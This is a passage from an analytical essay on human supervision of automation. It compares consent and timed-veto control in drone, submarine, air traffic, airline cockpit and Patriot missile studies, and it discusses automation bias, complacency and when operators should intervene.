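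The case against the timed veto rests on very few events. Manual control had the most strikes, and the timeline and recommendation levels tied for the fewest, so at most three of the seven strikes in the busy sessions could have occurred under the timed veto.

The three people with the timed veto nominally had 15 chances to save a withdrawn target, and they correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. This suggests that they stopped nearly nine in ten wrongful strikes, but the rate is approximate because the actual number of chances depended on where each participant had sent the drones.

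Participants used the veto box for only five of the 13 cancellations. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as evidence that participants understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes. The deletions also suggest that many of the cancellations did not depend on the 30-second window, since a participant who read the chat message early could change the route before the box appeared.

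People with the timed veto may have shown automation bias, as Cummings and Mitchell conclude, but participants with manual control made more of the same errors with no automated firing to defer to. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the manual errors to a heavy workload, a habitual pattern of scanning the screens, and the short time between a withdrawal and the scheduled strike. The short time could also explain the errors under the timed veto.

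The errors still call for different remedies. A participant with manual control pressed a button to fire at a withdrawn target, so designers could disable the button when commanders withdraw a target. A participant with the timed veto failed to stop a strike that was already coming. Designers could have the withdrawal suspend the strike until the participant approves the strike, which would replace the veto with a consent requirement for that one target.

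### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Cummings and Mitchell contrast their findings with those of Ruff and colleagues by treating the recommendation level as the closest equivalent to management by consent. The recommendation level had the worst score, so on this comparison consent appears to have failed. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that performance can drop sharply under consent.

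At the recommendation level, participants armed and fired by hand, as they did with the timeline, and were never asked to approve a strike. The computer only highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested asking commanders to postpone a target. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, the actual consent level, because they considered it too similar to the levels they tested.

The postponements explain much of the poor result. The simulation approved a request with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds before the deadline. That works out to a 49 per cent chance for a request made five minutes ahead and 12 per cent for one made a minute ahead. Participants knew that early requests did better, but not by how much. Many kept asking until the last moment, while other drones waited. They also tried to rearrange the whole schedule when they needed to deal with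 the next few minutes. These results don't show what would have happened if the computer had prepared each strike and waited for a click.

The tasks also differed. Ruff and colleagues studied target acquisition with an aid whose reliability varied, so it could help to have an operator check its proposals. In the MIT mission, planners had already chosen the targets, and arming and firing mostly required good timing. The computer could do this for four drones at once, and its actions were appropriate unless the orders had changed. Requiring consent might have caused participants to miss some of the twenty-second windows, though nobody tested this.

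Mitchell and colleagues also chose a scoring system that favoured speed over caution. Destroying a medium-priority target of average difficulty earned 45 points, and destroying a withdrawn target lost 45. A wrongful strike therefore reduced the final score by as much as missing one such target, or about 4 per cent of the maximum (arithmetic). The researchers recognised that such a strike could be far more serious in practice, citing friendly-fire accidents with the Patriot missile system, so they also counted wrongful strikes separately.

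### How an average can hide a severe error

An invented example shows how a system can look better on average and also be more dangerous. Suppose each mission has 19 valid targets and one withdrawn target. Destroying a valid target earns 45 points, and destroying the withdrawn one loses 45.

| | Consent | Timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets destroyed per mission | 15 | 17 |
| Withdrawn targets destroyed per 100 missions | 2 | 10 |
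| Average points per mission | 674.1 | 760.5 |

The timed veto scores almost 13 per cent higher, although wrongful strikes are five times as common. The two extra valid targets add 90 points to every mission, while the extra wrongful strikes subtract only 3.6 on average.

Which system is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Over 100 missions, the timed veto destroys 200 more valid targets than consent and eight more withdrawn ones, or 25 valid targets for each additional wrongful strike. If a wrongful strike is worse than missing 25 valid targets, consent is the better choice. Photographing the wrong building with a reconnaissance drone would probably be much less serious than missing 25 valid targets, but bombing the wrong building could be much more serious.

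A small experiment is unlikely to detect such a difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 2 per cent from 10 per cent with a standard test, researchers would need roughly 140 missions under each system (arithmetic). Mitchell and colleagues had six sessions for each type of support, so the p-value of 0.878 provides little evidence about whether the timed veto increases wrongful strikes. The average score is easier to measure because every target in every session contributes to it.

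Cummings and Mitchell conclude, much as in the example, that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if operators score higher with it, but may suit passive missions such as reconnaissance. Mitchell and colleagues judged the timeline to offer the best balance of performance and drawbacks. It produced at least moderate results throughout, with low workload and few wrongful strikes, although the computer made no decisions.

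### Habitual approval, mixed levels and the number of drones

Requiring consent can lose its protective effect if people approve proposals out of habit, without judging them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues, who tested operators with four, six and eight armed drones. The drones proposed plans, which the operator could accept, reject or replace with an alternative. In one experiment, operators had become "attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". They struck more non-targets under the higher levels of automation.

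Using consent for some tasks and a veto for others adds another complication. Porat and colleagues report that Calhoun and colleagues (2011) varied the level of automation separately for two linked tasks: assigning sensor work to drones and planning the drones' routes. Operators did better on both tasks when the levels matched. Porat and colleagues attribute this to fewer problems with mode awareness, the operator's ability to keep track of what the automation is doing.

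The finding bears on the rule that machines may analyse information freely but should wait for approval before acting. This split may be safer, but it can also confuse people about which tasks are theirs, and the MIT experiment may be an example. With the timed veto, the computer handled firing while participants handled routes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants readily changed routes because they saw them as their own job, but hesitated to interfere with firing because they saw it as the computer's. The experiment had no condition with matched levels of autonomy, so it can't confirm this explanation.

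Operators also need to keep track of more drones as the machine takes over more of the work. In the MIT experiment, lack of situation awareness caused 63 per cent of wait time in the quiet sessions and 72 per cent in the busy ones, and these proportions did not differ significantly between types of support. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* includes wait times in a computer model of how many drones one person can control, which reduced the predicted number by up to 67 per cent. Under highly automated management by exception, the time lost when operators failed to notice that a drone needed them still reduced the number by 36 per cent, for example from ten drones to about six.

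## Submarine tracking and how people come to rely on the machine

A submarine's crew tracks the vessels around it, known as contacts, and must work out what each one is. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft (2021) simulated this work to compare automation that recommends a classification with automation that carries it out. One group classified contacts unaided, a second received recommendations but still did the classifying, and a third had the automation do it. Late in the task, the automation began to make mistakes.

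Participants whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice its mistakes than those whose automation only made recommendations. However, their workload fell and their situation awareness did not decline.

The result is consistent with the error counts in the drone missions. But the drone participants expected errors from the start, whereas the submarine automation started making errors only after a long stretch of correct work. The submarine task is closer to what an operator faces when a dependable system develops a fault.

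The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of requiring confirmation. Participants who received recommendations still had to make every classification themselves, so they had a reason to look at every contact. At the consent level, where they would only have had to click to confirm, they might have noticed fewer mistakes.

### Why the unchanged situation awareness matters

Measures of situation awareness showed no loss among the submarine participants who missed the automation's mistakes. If they had missed the mistakes for the usual reason, that operators lose situation awareness when they take little part in a task, they should also have known less about the contacts. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, add to the usual explanation that operators are more likely to respond slowly or inaccurately to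 a failure when the automation was doing more.

The measures may have been too coarse to detect a real loss of awareness, or people may know the situation well but not compare it with what the machine has done. Suppose a contact's slow, wandering course marks it as a fishing boat, but the automation labels it a merchant ship. A participant who reported the contact's position, course and speed correctly but never looked at the label would score well on awareness and still miss the error.

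If the second explanation is right, a better picture of the surrounding sea would help people catch more errors only if they also had a reason to look at the label.

An older experiment also suggests that people can supervise a machine poorly even when they can still do its job. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three flight tasks at once: tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and managing fuel. For three groups of six, one task was automated for ten minutes and then returned to manual control. Participants did about as well afterwards as before. But during the automated period, they reported only 50 per cent of the automation's small lapses in tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management.

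With only six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. The researchers also asked for reports after only some of the blocks so that people wouldn't hunt for lapses, and this probably lowered the percentages. Still, ten minutes of automation seems to have harmed people's supervision more than their skill.

### How reliance forms

Ordinary experience with a machine that mostly works can lead people to rely on it. Suppose a machine labels contacts and is right nine times out of ten. An operator who checks every label has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors in the first ten. After that, further checks seem to accomplish little and other tasks clearly need attention, so the operator turns to those and starts checking only one label in ten.

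Over the next 50 labels, the machine makes about five errors. The operator checks five of the labels and has a 59 per cent chance of finding them all correct. If they are, the machine seems more accurate to the operator than it is, and even occasional checks may seem excessive.

The loop sustains itself because checking catches individual errors and is also how the operator learns how often the machine is wrong. An operator who checks less therefore loses the information that would show they need to check more. Recommendations interrupt this loop because the operator has to deal with each one, and so sees the machine's errors as often as it makes them, though they may not recognise them as errors. When the machine acts by itself, the operator has to look for its errors.

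A conspicuous failure can interrupt people's growing reliance on a machine. People often miss an automated system's first failure but detect later ones more reliably. Experiments that plant many failures in one session may therefore overestimate how well an operator would catch a single failure after months of reliable operation.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided early evidence for several of these steps. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, doing the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20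 minutes, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than the others did.

The second experiment in the 1992 report used much the same arrangement with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and each moved the pointer on one of four gauges out of its normal range.

| Group | Malfunctions handled by the automation per block | Left for the participant |
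|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

When the automation worked, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds of the malfunction starting, the simulation reset the gauge. Participants received feedback for a correct response, but a missed malfunction disappeared, so someone who wasn't watching the gauges had little chance of learning that the automation had failed.

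The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability detected more than 80 per cent of the failures, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without changing the participants' job. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group, although both groups had detected them well during manual practice.

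The number of failures can't explain this gap. Over the ten blocks with automation, each participant in the varying group had 45 failures to catch. Participants in the constant group had the same number on average, with 20 at high reliability and 70 at low (calculated figures). Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of something when they first encounter it and keeps that view as long as later encounters look the same. Reliability that changed every ten minutes would have made it harder to settle on such a view.

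More surprisingly, the researchers found no significant difference between people whose machine had constant high reliability and those whose machine had constant low reliability. A machine that missed seven of 16 malfunctions seems to have made people about as complacent as one that missed two. Each subgroup had only six people, so the study could have missed a real difference, but the results show no sign that people matched their checking closely to the machine's error rate.

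The effect depended on people having other tasks to do. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation simply makes people lazy or trusting. Participants in the 1992 study were instructed to focus on tracking and fuel while also supervising the automation, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

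Fatigue and boredom also have to be distinguished from reliance. In a flight simulation with one failure in a half-hour session, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and people doing a simple visual watch-keeping task showed the same decline. Some of the drop in detection over a session would probably occur without a machine to rely on. But fatigue and boredom wouldn't explain the difference between constant and varying reliability, because both groups worked for the same length of time.

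### Trust as a feeling, reliance as behaviour

Trust is what a person feels or believes about a machine, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a label unopened. An overloaded operator may rely on a machine they distrust because they have no time to check it, while a conscientious one may check a machine they trust completely because the job requires it.

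Griffiths and colleagues measured people's trust and their responses to failures in simulated air traffic control. They asked 204 students to keep aircraft safely apart. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher and then added a line to an event log, which is an act-then-inform design. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the participant decided whether to intervene. In both conditions the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The simulation paused every three minutes for participants to rate their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10.

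People whose automation only highlighted aircraft resolved the conflicts it missed faster than people whose automation acted for them. This difference may reflect practice as well as attention. The first group resolved every conflict themselves and had to tell real conflicts from 18 near-misses, while the second group needed to intervene only when the automation failed.

When participants' trust rose above their own average, they then resolved more of the missed conflicts. In an earlier experiment led by Griffiths, which used only the acting automation, people responded more slowly after their trust rose. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns accuracy and the second speed. But they make it hard to argue that rising trust is a reliable warning that someone has stopped paying attention.

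As in the drone missions, people may also trust a machine more because they haven't seen its errors. Two participants might both raise their trust rating to 8 out of 10, one after watching the automation resolve several conflicts correctly and the other after not looking for ten minutes and hearing no alarm.

Griffiths and colleagues also found that people resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. So the same person may supervise the same machine less well late in a shift than at the start. The level of automation did not significantly change how any of these states related to performance.

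### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers hold a more general version of the claim, that the more a machine does, the better the results when it works and the worse when it fails. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of one function or also took on a later one, such as choosing an action after analysing the situation.

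Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, counting differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
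|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The results fit the lumberjack effect, though the reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. However, "performance after the automation broke down" refers to how well people did the task by hand once the machine had stopped altogether, not how well they noticed its mistakes while it was still working. Noticing those mistakes matters most at the veto level.

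The average for situation awareness also can't show that people miss a machine's errors because they have lost awareness, because Onnasch and colleagues used some of those misses to measure the loss. They counted some errors, including cases where people followed wrong advice without realising it, as indirect evidence of lost awareness. The submarine experiment is more informative on this point because it separated awareness from error detection.

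Onnasch and colleagues also reported that the trade-off was much stronger in experiments where the automation ranged from helping people analyse a situation to choosing actions for them. Across six such experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Judging by the published correlations, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. Choosing actions themselves may plausibly keep people prepared to take over, but two experiments are weak support for a design rule.

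In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Airline pilots performed better with more automation while it worked. Air traffic controllers showed no significant relationship on any measure, and neither did the MIT data on four armed drones, which the meta-analysis scored for routine performance and situation awareness. In another drone study, by Calhoun and colleagues, more automation was associated with worse routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning thought these results offered little guidance for designing a power station.

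These zeros are also weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. The method treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment is likely to score zero even if the effect is real.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a test in which crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

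Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with an objection that seems hard to answer. The failure in the simulator was a valve in the plant's pressure relief system that didn't close, while the procedure system helping the crew apparently went on working. A better assistant would naturally help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the assistant to become unavailable or suggest a wrong step.

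Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper somewhat supports this. In 2018 they previewed what appears to be the same experiment, in a table that listed its task performance results in the column for routine performance and left the column for performance after a breakdown empty.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed real differences. It also had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed, but experienced operators may notice a risk that doesn't show up in a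 handful of simulator runs.

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the definition of failure in 2024, pointing out that automation can work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing, for example when a faulty sensor triggers it, and that laboratory studies mostly ignore such cases. The criticism is fair. Laboratory studies tend to plant unexplained errors at random, whereas errors in real workplaces often have causes that experienced people learn to recognise, such as weather or terrain that the machine handles badly. Knowing these conditions lets an expert check the machine's work selectively, which a student facing random errors cannot do.

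The critics are therefore right that there is too little evidence from experts to support general predictions. But the nuclear experiment doesn't show that experts will notice when a machine acts wrongly on their behalf, because it seems never to have put them in that position. The student experiments on submarines and air traffic are more relevant to that question, despite their artificial setting.

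### When it is reasonable not to check

All this research risks blaming the person for every missed error. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that checking rarely may be rational when errors are rare, so someone should be called complacent only if they check less often than an optimal standard requires. A missed error doesn't prove this, because someone who meets that standard will still miss some.

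A simple calculation shows what such a standard might look like. Let p be the chance that a label is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of one check. A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c. If a check reveals four errors in five and takes ten seconds, the loss has to exceed the following amounts of the operator's time:

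| Error rate | Loss above which a ten-second check pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 2 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | About 21 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 35 hours |

An operator still needs to check a machine that very rarely makes errors if the possible loss is large. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes people who search sonar images of the ocean floor for threats and often go through entire datasets without finding one. Nearly every check would confirm that nothing is there, but a missed threat can be lethal. That is far worse than losing 35 hours of work, so by this calculation the checks would be worthwhile even at one error in 10,000. Checking the labels on holiday photographs, by contrast, probably wouldn't be worthwhile even at one error in ten.

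The calculation assumes that the operator knows the machine's error rate, but operators usually have to estimate it. An operator who checks 50 labels and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the machine errs less than once in 1,000 labels, they would need to check about 3,000 without finding an error. Few people will check that many, and the error rate may change in the meantime, as it did in the submarine task. Some checking is therefore worthwhile just to estimate the error rate, especially after a software update or a move to unfamiliar waters.

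This also makes the gauge experiments harder to interpret. People who saw reliability change every ten minutes had more to learn from each check, so it may have been rational for them to check more often than people whose automation's reliability never changed. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants which tasks to focus on but apparently didn't specify how much a missed malfunction counted relative to a tracking error. Without that weighting, nobody can calculate how often participants should have checked the gauges, so the diagnosis of "complacency" remains partly unproven.

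This defense is weakest for the participants whose automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions. They had 70 failures to catch, far more than enough to learn that the automation was unreliable, but they still caught few of them. If they were making a deliberate trade-off, they must have valued the gauges very little. More likely, they were no longer checking the gauges often enough to learn how bad the automation was.

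The standard also depends on whose losses count. Checking takes the operator's time and effort, but a wrong label may harm someone else, such as the crew of a fishing boat that a submarine has classified as hostile. An operator can therefore have good reason to check rarely even when protecting the crew would require far more checking.

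## Air traffic control and the problem of when to step in

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether and when to overrule the machine. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied that decision in air traffic control and concluded that stepping in early and stepping in late are both difficult, for different reasons. Having the machine wait for approval may not avoid the problem. When Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested airline pilots under such an arrangement, the pilots often approved proposals without noticing the conflicts in them.

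### A silent aircraft under the rules of the future

In the mid-1990s, American aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes, heights and speeds and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other traffic. Controllers would stop directing each aircraft and would step in only in exceptional situations, such as when crews could not resolve a conflict or airspace became too busy. Although controllers would be delegating mostly to other people rather than to a machine, they would be in the same position as an operator with a veto.

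Management by exception is older than computers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, the theorist of factory management, recommended that an assistant go through all reports and point out the exceptions before the manager saw them. Engineers later gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods object that this leaves open what an exception is. They call a departure from what people expect an anomaly, and reserve "exception" for a judgement that those in charge are not handling the situation well, or soon won't be. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but the controller has no exception to manage if one crew has seen the other aircraft and is about to turn.

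Dekker and Woods could not observe free flight, because it did not exist, so they invented incidents that could happen in it. They brought together four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. The six prepared with mock pages from future handbooks, then worked on each problem together around a still picture of a future radar display, marking possible movements on it. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many outcomes as possible.

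In the paper's most detailed incident, two streams of traffic cross, and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its altitude-reporting equipment may have failed too, and the aircraft had just announced a climb, so nobody knows how high it is. The aircraft is heading for its home base, where its airline has maintenance facilities, but it might land somewhere nearer.

The participants first wanted to know the aircraft's altitude and its crew's intentions. One controller expected the aircraft to head for the nearest suitable airport. Another expected it to fly to the approach and circle there until its scheduled arrival, but the pilot doubted this. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, whose engine data might show whether the aircraft was climbing, but this would have required a lot of coordination.

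They then went through the possible interventions, from the most forceful to the least:

| Proposal | Objection from the group |
|---|---|
| Take direct control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | A "mad scramble", with perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Have every crew announce a manoeuvre before making it | Too many messages for a controller who is already busy |
| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody knows what those behind will do, and mixed control could push aircraft together |
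| Broadcast a warning about the silent aircraft | Nobody can say where it is going |

The announcements would have worked much like a timed veto, since the controller could have objected before each manoeuvre. In the end one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That was optimistic, because the fault might have affected the equipment those displays depend on. The group never agreed on an intervention.

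### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods identify three decisions that depend on each other: when to step in, how many aircraft to take over, and how much authority to take from each. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will involve, so the intervention has to cover many. This slows traffic, restricts crews who may see no reason for it, and gives the controller back the work that free flight was supposed to remove. A controller who waits can identify the aircraft at risk, but has time to instruct only a few of them and must first find out what their crews have done and plan to do next.

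An invented case shows how the time runs out. The silent aircraft and another are each flying eight nautical miles a minute on paths that cross at right angles, and they will reach the crossing at the same time. Since nobody knows the silent aircraft's height, the controller has to turn the other one so that they pass five miles apart. The controller needs a minute to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic and 15 seconds to instruct each aircraft.

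Ten minutes before the crossing, the silent aircraft could go several ways, and 12 aircraft might be in its path. Five minutes before, it has flown past the nearest airport, and four aircraft might still be in its path. Two minutes before, only one is at risk.

| Controller steps in | Aircraft to instruct | Last aircraft starts turning | Turn it needs | Aircraft turned unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
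| 10 minutes before | 12 | 6 minutes before | 8° | 11 |
| 5 minutes before | 4 | 3 minutes before | 17° | 3 |
| 2 minutes before | 1 | 45 seconds before | 72° | 0 |

The angles are calculated as if the turn were instant. At this speed, an airliner needs more than a minute to change heading by 72° in an ordinary turn, so the best-informed intervention fails. The earliest intervention succeeds, but it moves 11 aircraft unnecessarily, or all 12 if the silent aircraft then diverts.

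Stepping in at five minutes works fairly well, but the controller can't tell that this is the right moment, because another minute might rule out three more aircraft or use up the time left. How serious this dilemma is depends on how fast evidence arrives compared with how fast the options disappear. It hardly arose in the four-drone missions, where a photograph held most of the evidence from the start and correcting a label took a few clicks. It would be far worse for a missile crew with seconds to decide.

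Dekker and Woods also argue that no training or experience can remove the dilemma, but an exercise with six people working from still pictures cannot establish that. The exercise was not timed, so it did not show anyone intervening too late. The claim that late intervention is difficult therefore rests on the participants' judgement and the researchers' reasoning. The researchers also did not compare the exercise with present-day control, where a silent aircraft is a problem too, although the controller directs the traffic around it. Dekker and Woods do report that other incidents in their series, including thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, involved the same linked decisions.

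As a real precedent, they also cite a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, which described supervisors of newly automated equipment who could see little of what it was doing. The supervisors didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction of a fault, so they often let faults grow.

Experience may also teach controllers less than expected about when to step in. After a narrow escape, they are likely to step in earlier next time. But once they have moved the traffic, no conflict occurs, and they cannot tell whether they needed to act. If nothing ever seems to go wrong, they may gradually return to waiting longer, until there is another close call. Dekker and Woods base this on conversations with practitioners and did not observe it over time.

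### What a better alert can change

Dekker and Woods argue that using a computer to predict conflicts and alert the controller only moves the decision of when to intervene into the device, because somebody has to choose the threshold for the alert. If the threshold is low, the alert comes before anyone can tell whether it matters, and if it is high, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating.

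Made-up numbers help to test this argument. Of 1,000 pairs of aircraft that come fairly close, ten would get dangerously close without intervention. An alert ten minutes ahead flags those ten and 100 harmless pairs, so only one alert in 11 is genuine. An alert two minutes ahead flags the same ten and five harmless pairs, so two in three are genuine, but little time remains to act. As Dekker and Woods say, a later alert reduces false alarms but leaves less time.

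But a better predictor can improve both. If it flagged only ten harmless pairs at ten minutes, half of the early alerts would be genuine, and controllers would have much better reason to act on them. So Dekker and Woods seem too pessimistic when they write that automated detection does little to relieve the dilemma, at least where the uncertainty comes from forecasting flight paths.

The uncertainty about the silent aircraft came from a missing altitude and the intentions of people nobody could reach, neither of which could be calculated from radar data. A conflict predictor also can't determine whether the crews are already handling the problem. It detects anomalies, but the controller still has to decide which of them are exceptions.

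Another drawback of an alert is that it divides the work into a period when the machine does everything and one when the person does. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that had an engine failure at high altitude off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see this from their instruments. When they disconnected the autopilot, they were unprepared for the force they needed, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

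Dekker and Woods recommend that a machine show continuously how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that a supervisor can look into a difficulty before taking over. In the invented case, a controller who had followed events could skip the minute of rebuilding the picture, and the turn at two minutes would shrink from 72° to about 29°, which could decide whether the intervention works. But a controller who keeps up with every developing difficulty has less of the free attention that management by exception was meant to provide. The exercise didn't test such a display.

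The participants also suggested telling aircraft where not to go, which they had found easier in another incident than giving each one a route. Closing a block of airspace lets a controller act before knowing exactly which aircraft the problem will involve, and leaves the crews to work out their own way round.

### Pilots who consented without noticing

At the consent level, the human makes the decision when the machine proposes an action. Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception or full automation. The most common reason was that it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point.

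*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined how well pilots use that control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, the instructions controllers give about route, height and speed. Each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the machine from carrying out its proposals.

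*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong for the flight, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance may be sensible, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way. Pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

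When a 757 pilot enters a new runway in the flight computer, the computer deletes the stored altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. The restrictions still apply if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway. Olson reports that pilots often don't check for the deletion. The aircraft can then miss an altitude that the controller assigned, because the pilot agreed to the new runway without realizing that this also removed the restrictions.

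Olson cites a simulator study from his doctoral work in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened a page with the information needed to detect an error still missed it. He blames the cluttered page, which was full of similar-looking numbers. The figure covers one page and one error, so it isn't an overall rate for missed conflicts, but these pilots had at least opened the page, while a reviewer who never opens a label skips that step.

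Some pilots used a system that loaded controllers' clearances, sent as text messages over a data link, directly into the flight computer and autopilot controls. This made them less aware of the current state of their aircraft and less likely to notice the impossible "descent". When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. As with the preselected labels in the drone missions, saving a person the work of entering an answer may also have removed a reason to think about it.

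*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson's 1999 dissertation, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who assumes that controllers don't make mistakes has little reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in automation is more surprising, since a distrustful pilot ought to check more. Perhaps those pilots knew less about the automation and so were less sure what it would normally do. The dissertation and the 2001 article appear to report the same simulator study, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

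A second person's approval may add little. Many airlines have one pilot confirm what the other enters, but Olson cites research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors. He suggests that both pilots understand the situation in much the same way.

None of this shows that a veto would have worked better. Every pilot in the 2001 study worked under management by consent, so the study didn't measure how many more conflicts they would have missed if the automation had acted first. Consent would not have suited the controllers in the free-flight exercise either, since they already expected announcements alone to overwhelm them.

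Requiring confirmation guarantees that the machine will not go ahead while the person is absent or busy. It can also bring the review rate close to 100 per cent, but it does not guarantee a high catch rate. If pilots opened every proposal but recognised only three errors in four, a quarter of the errors would still take effect with a pilot's approval.

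## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can work at either the consent level or the veto level, depending on a switch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Both times the operators believed a hostile missile was coming. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries were in automatic mode, and an officer released their launchers without meaning to fire. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew decided to launch, according to the British inquiry, but its public summary doesn't give the mode.

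### Two modes and one switch

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. The radar detects and classifies objects, and operators in a control station watch the results. In semi-automatic mode, which is the consent level, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, which is a timed veto, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

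Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and more chance of confusing one object with another. Early studies found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous situations unreliably, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

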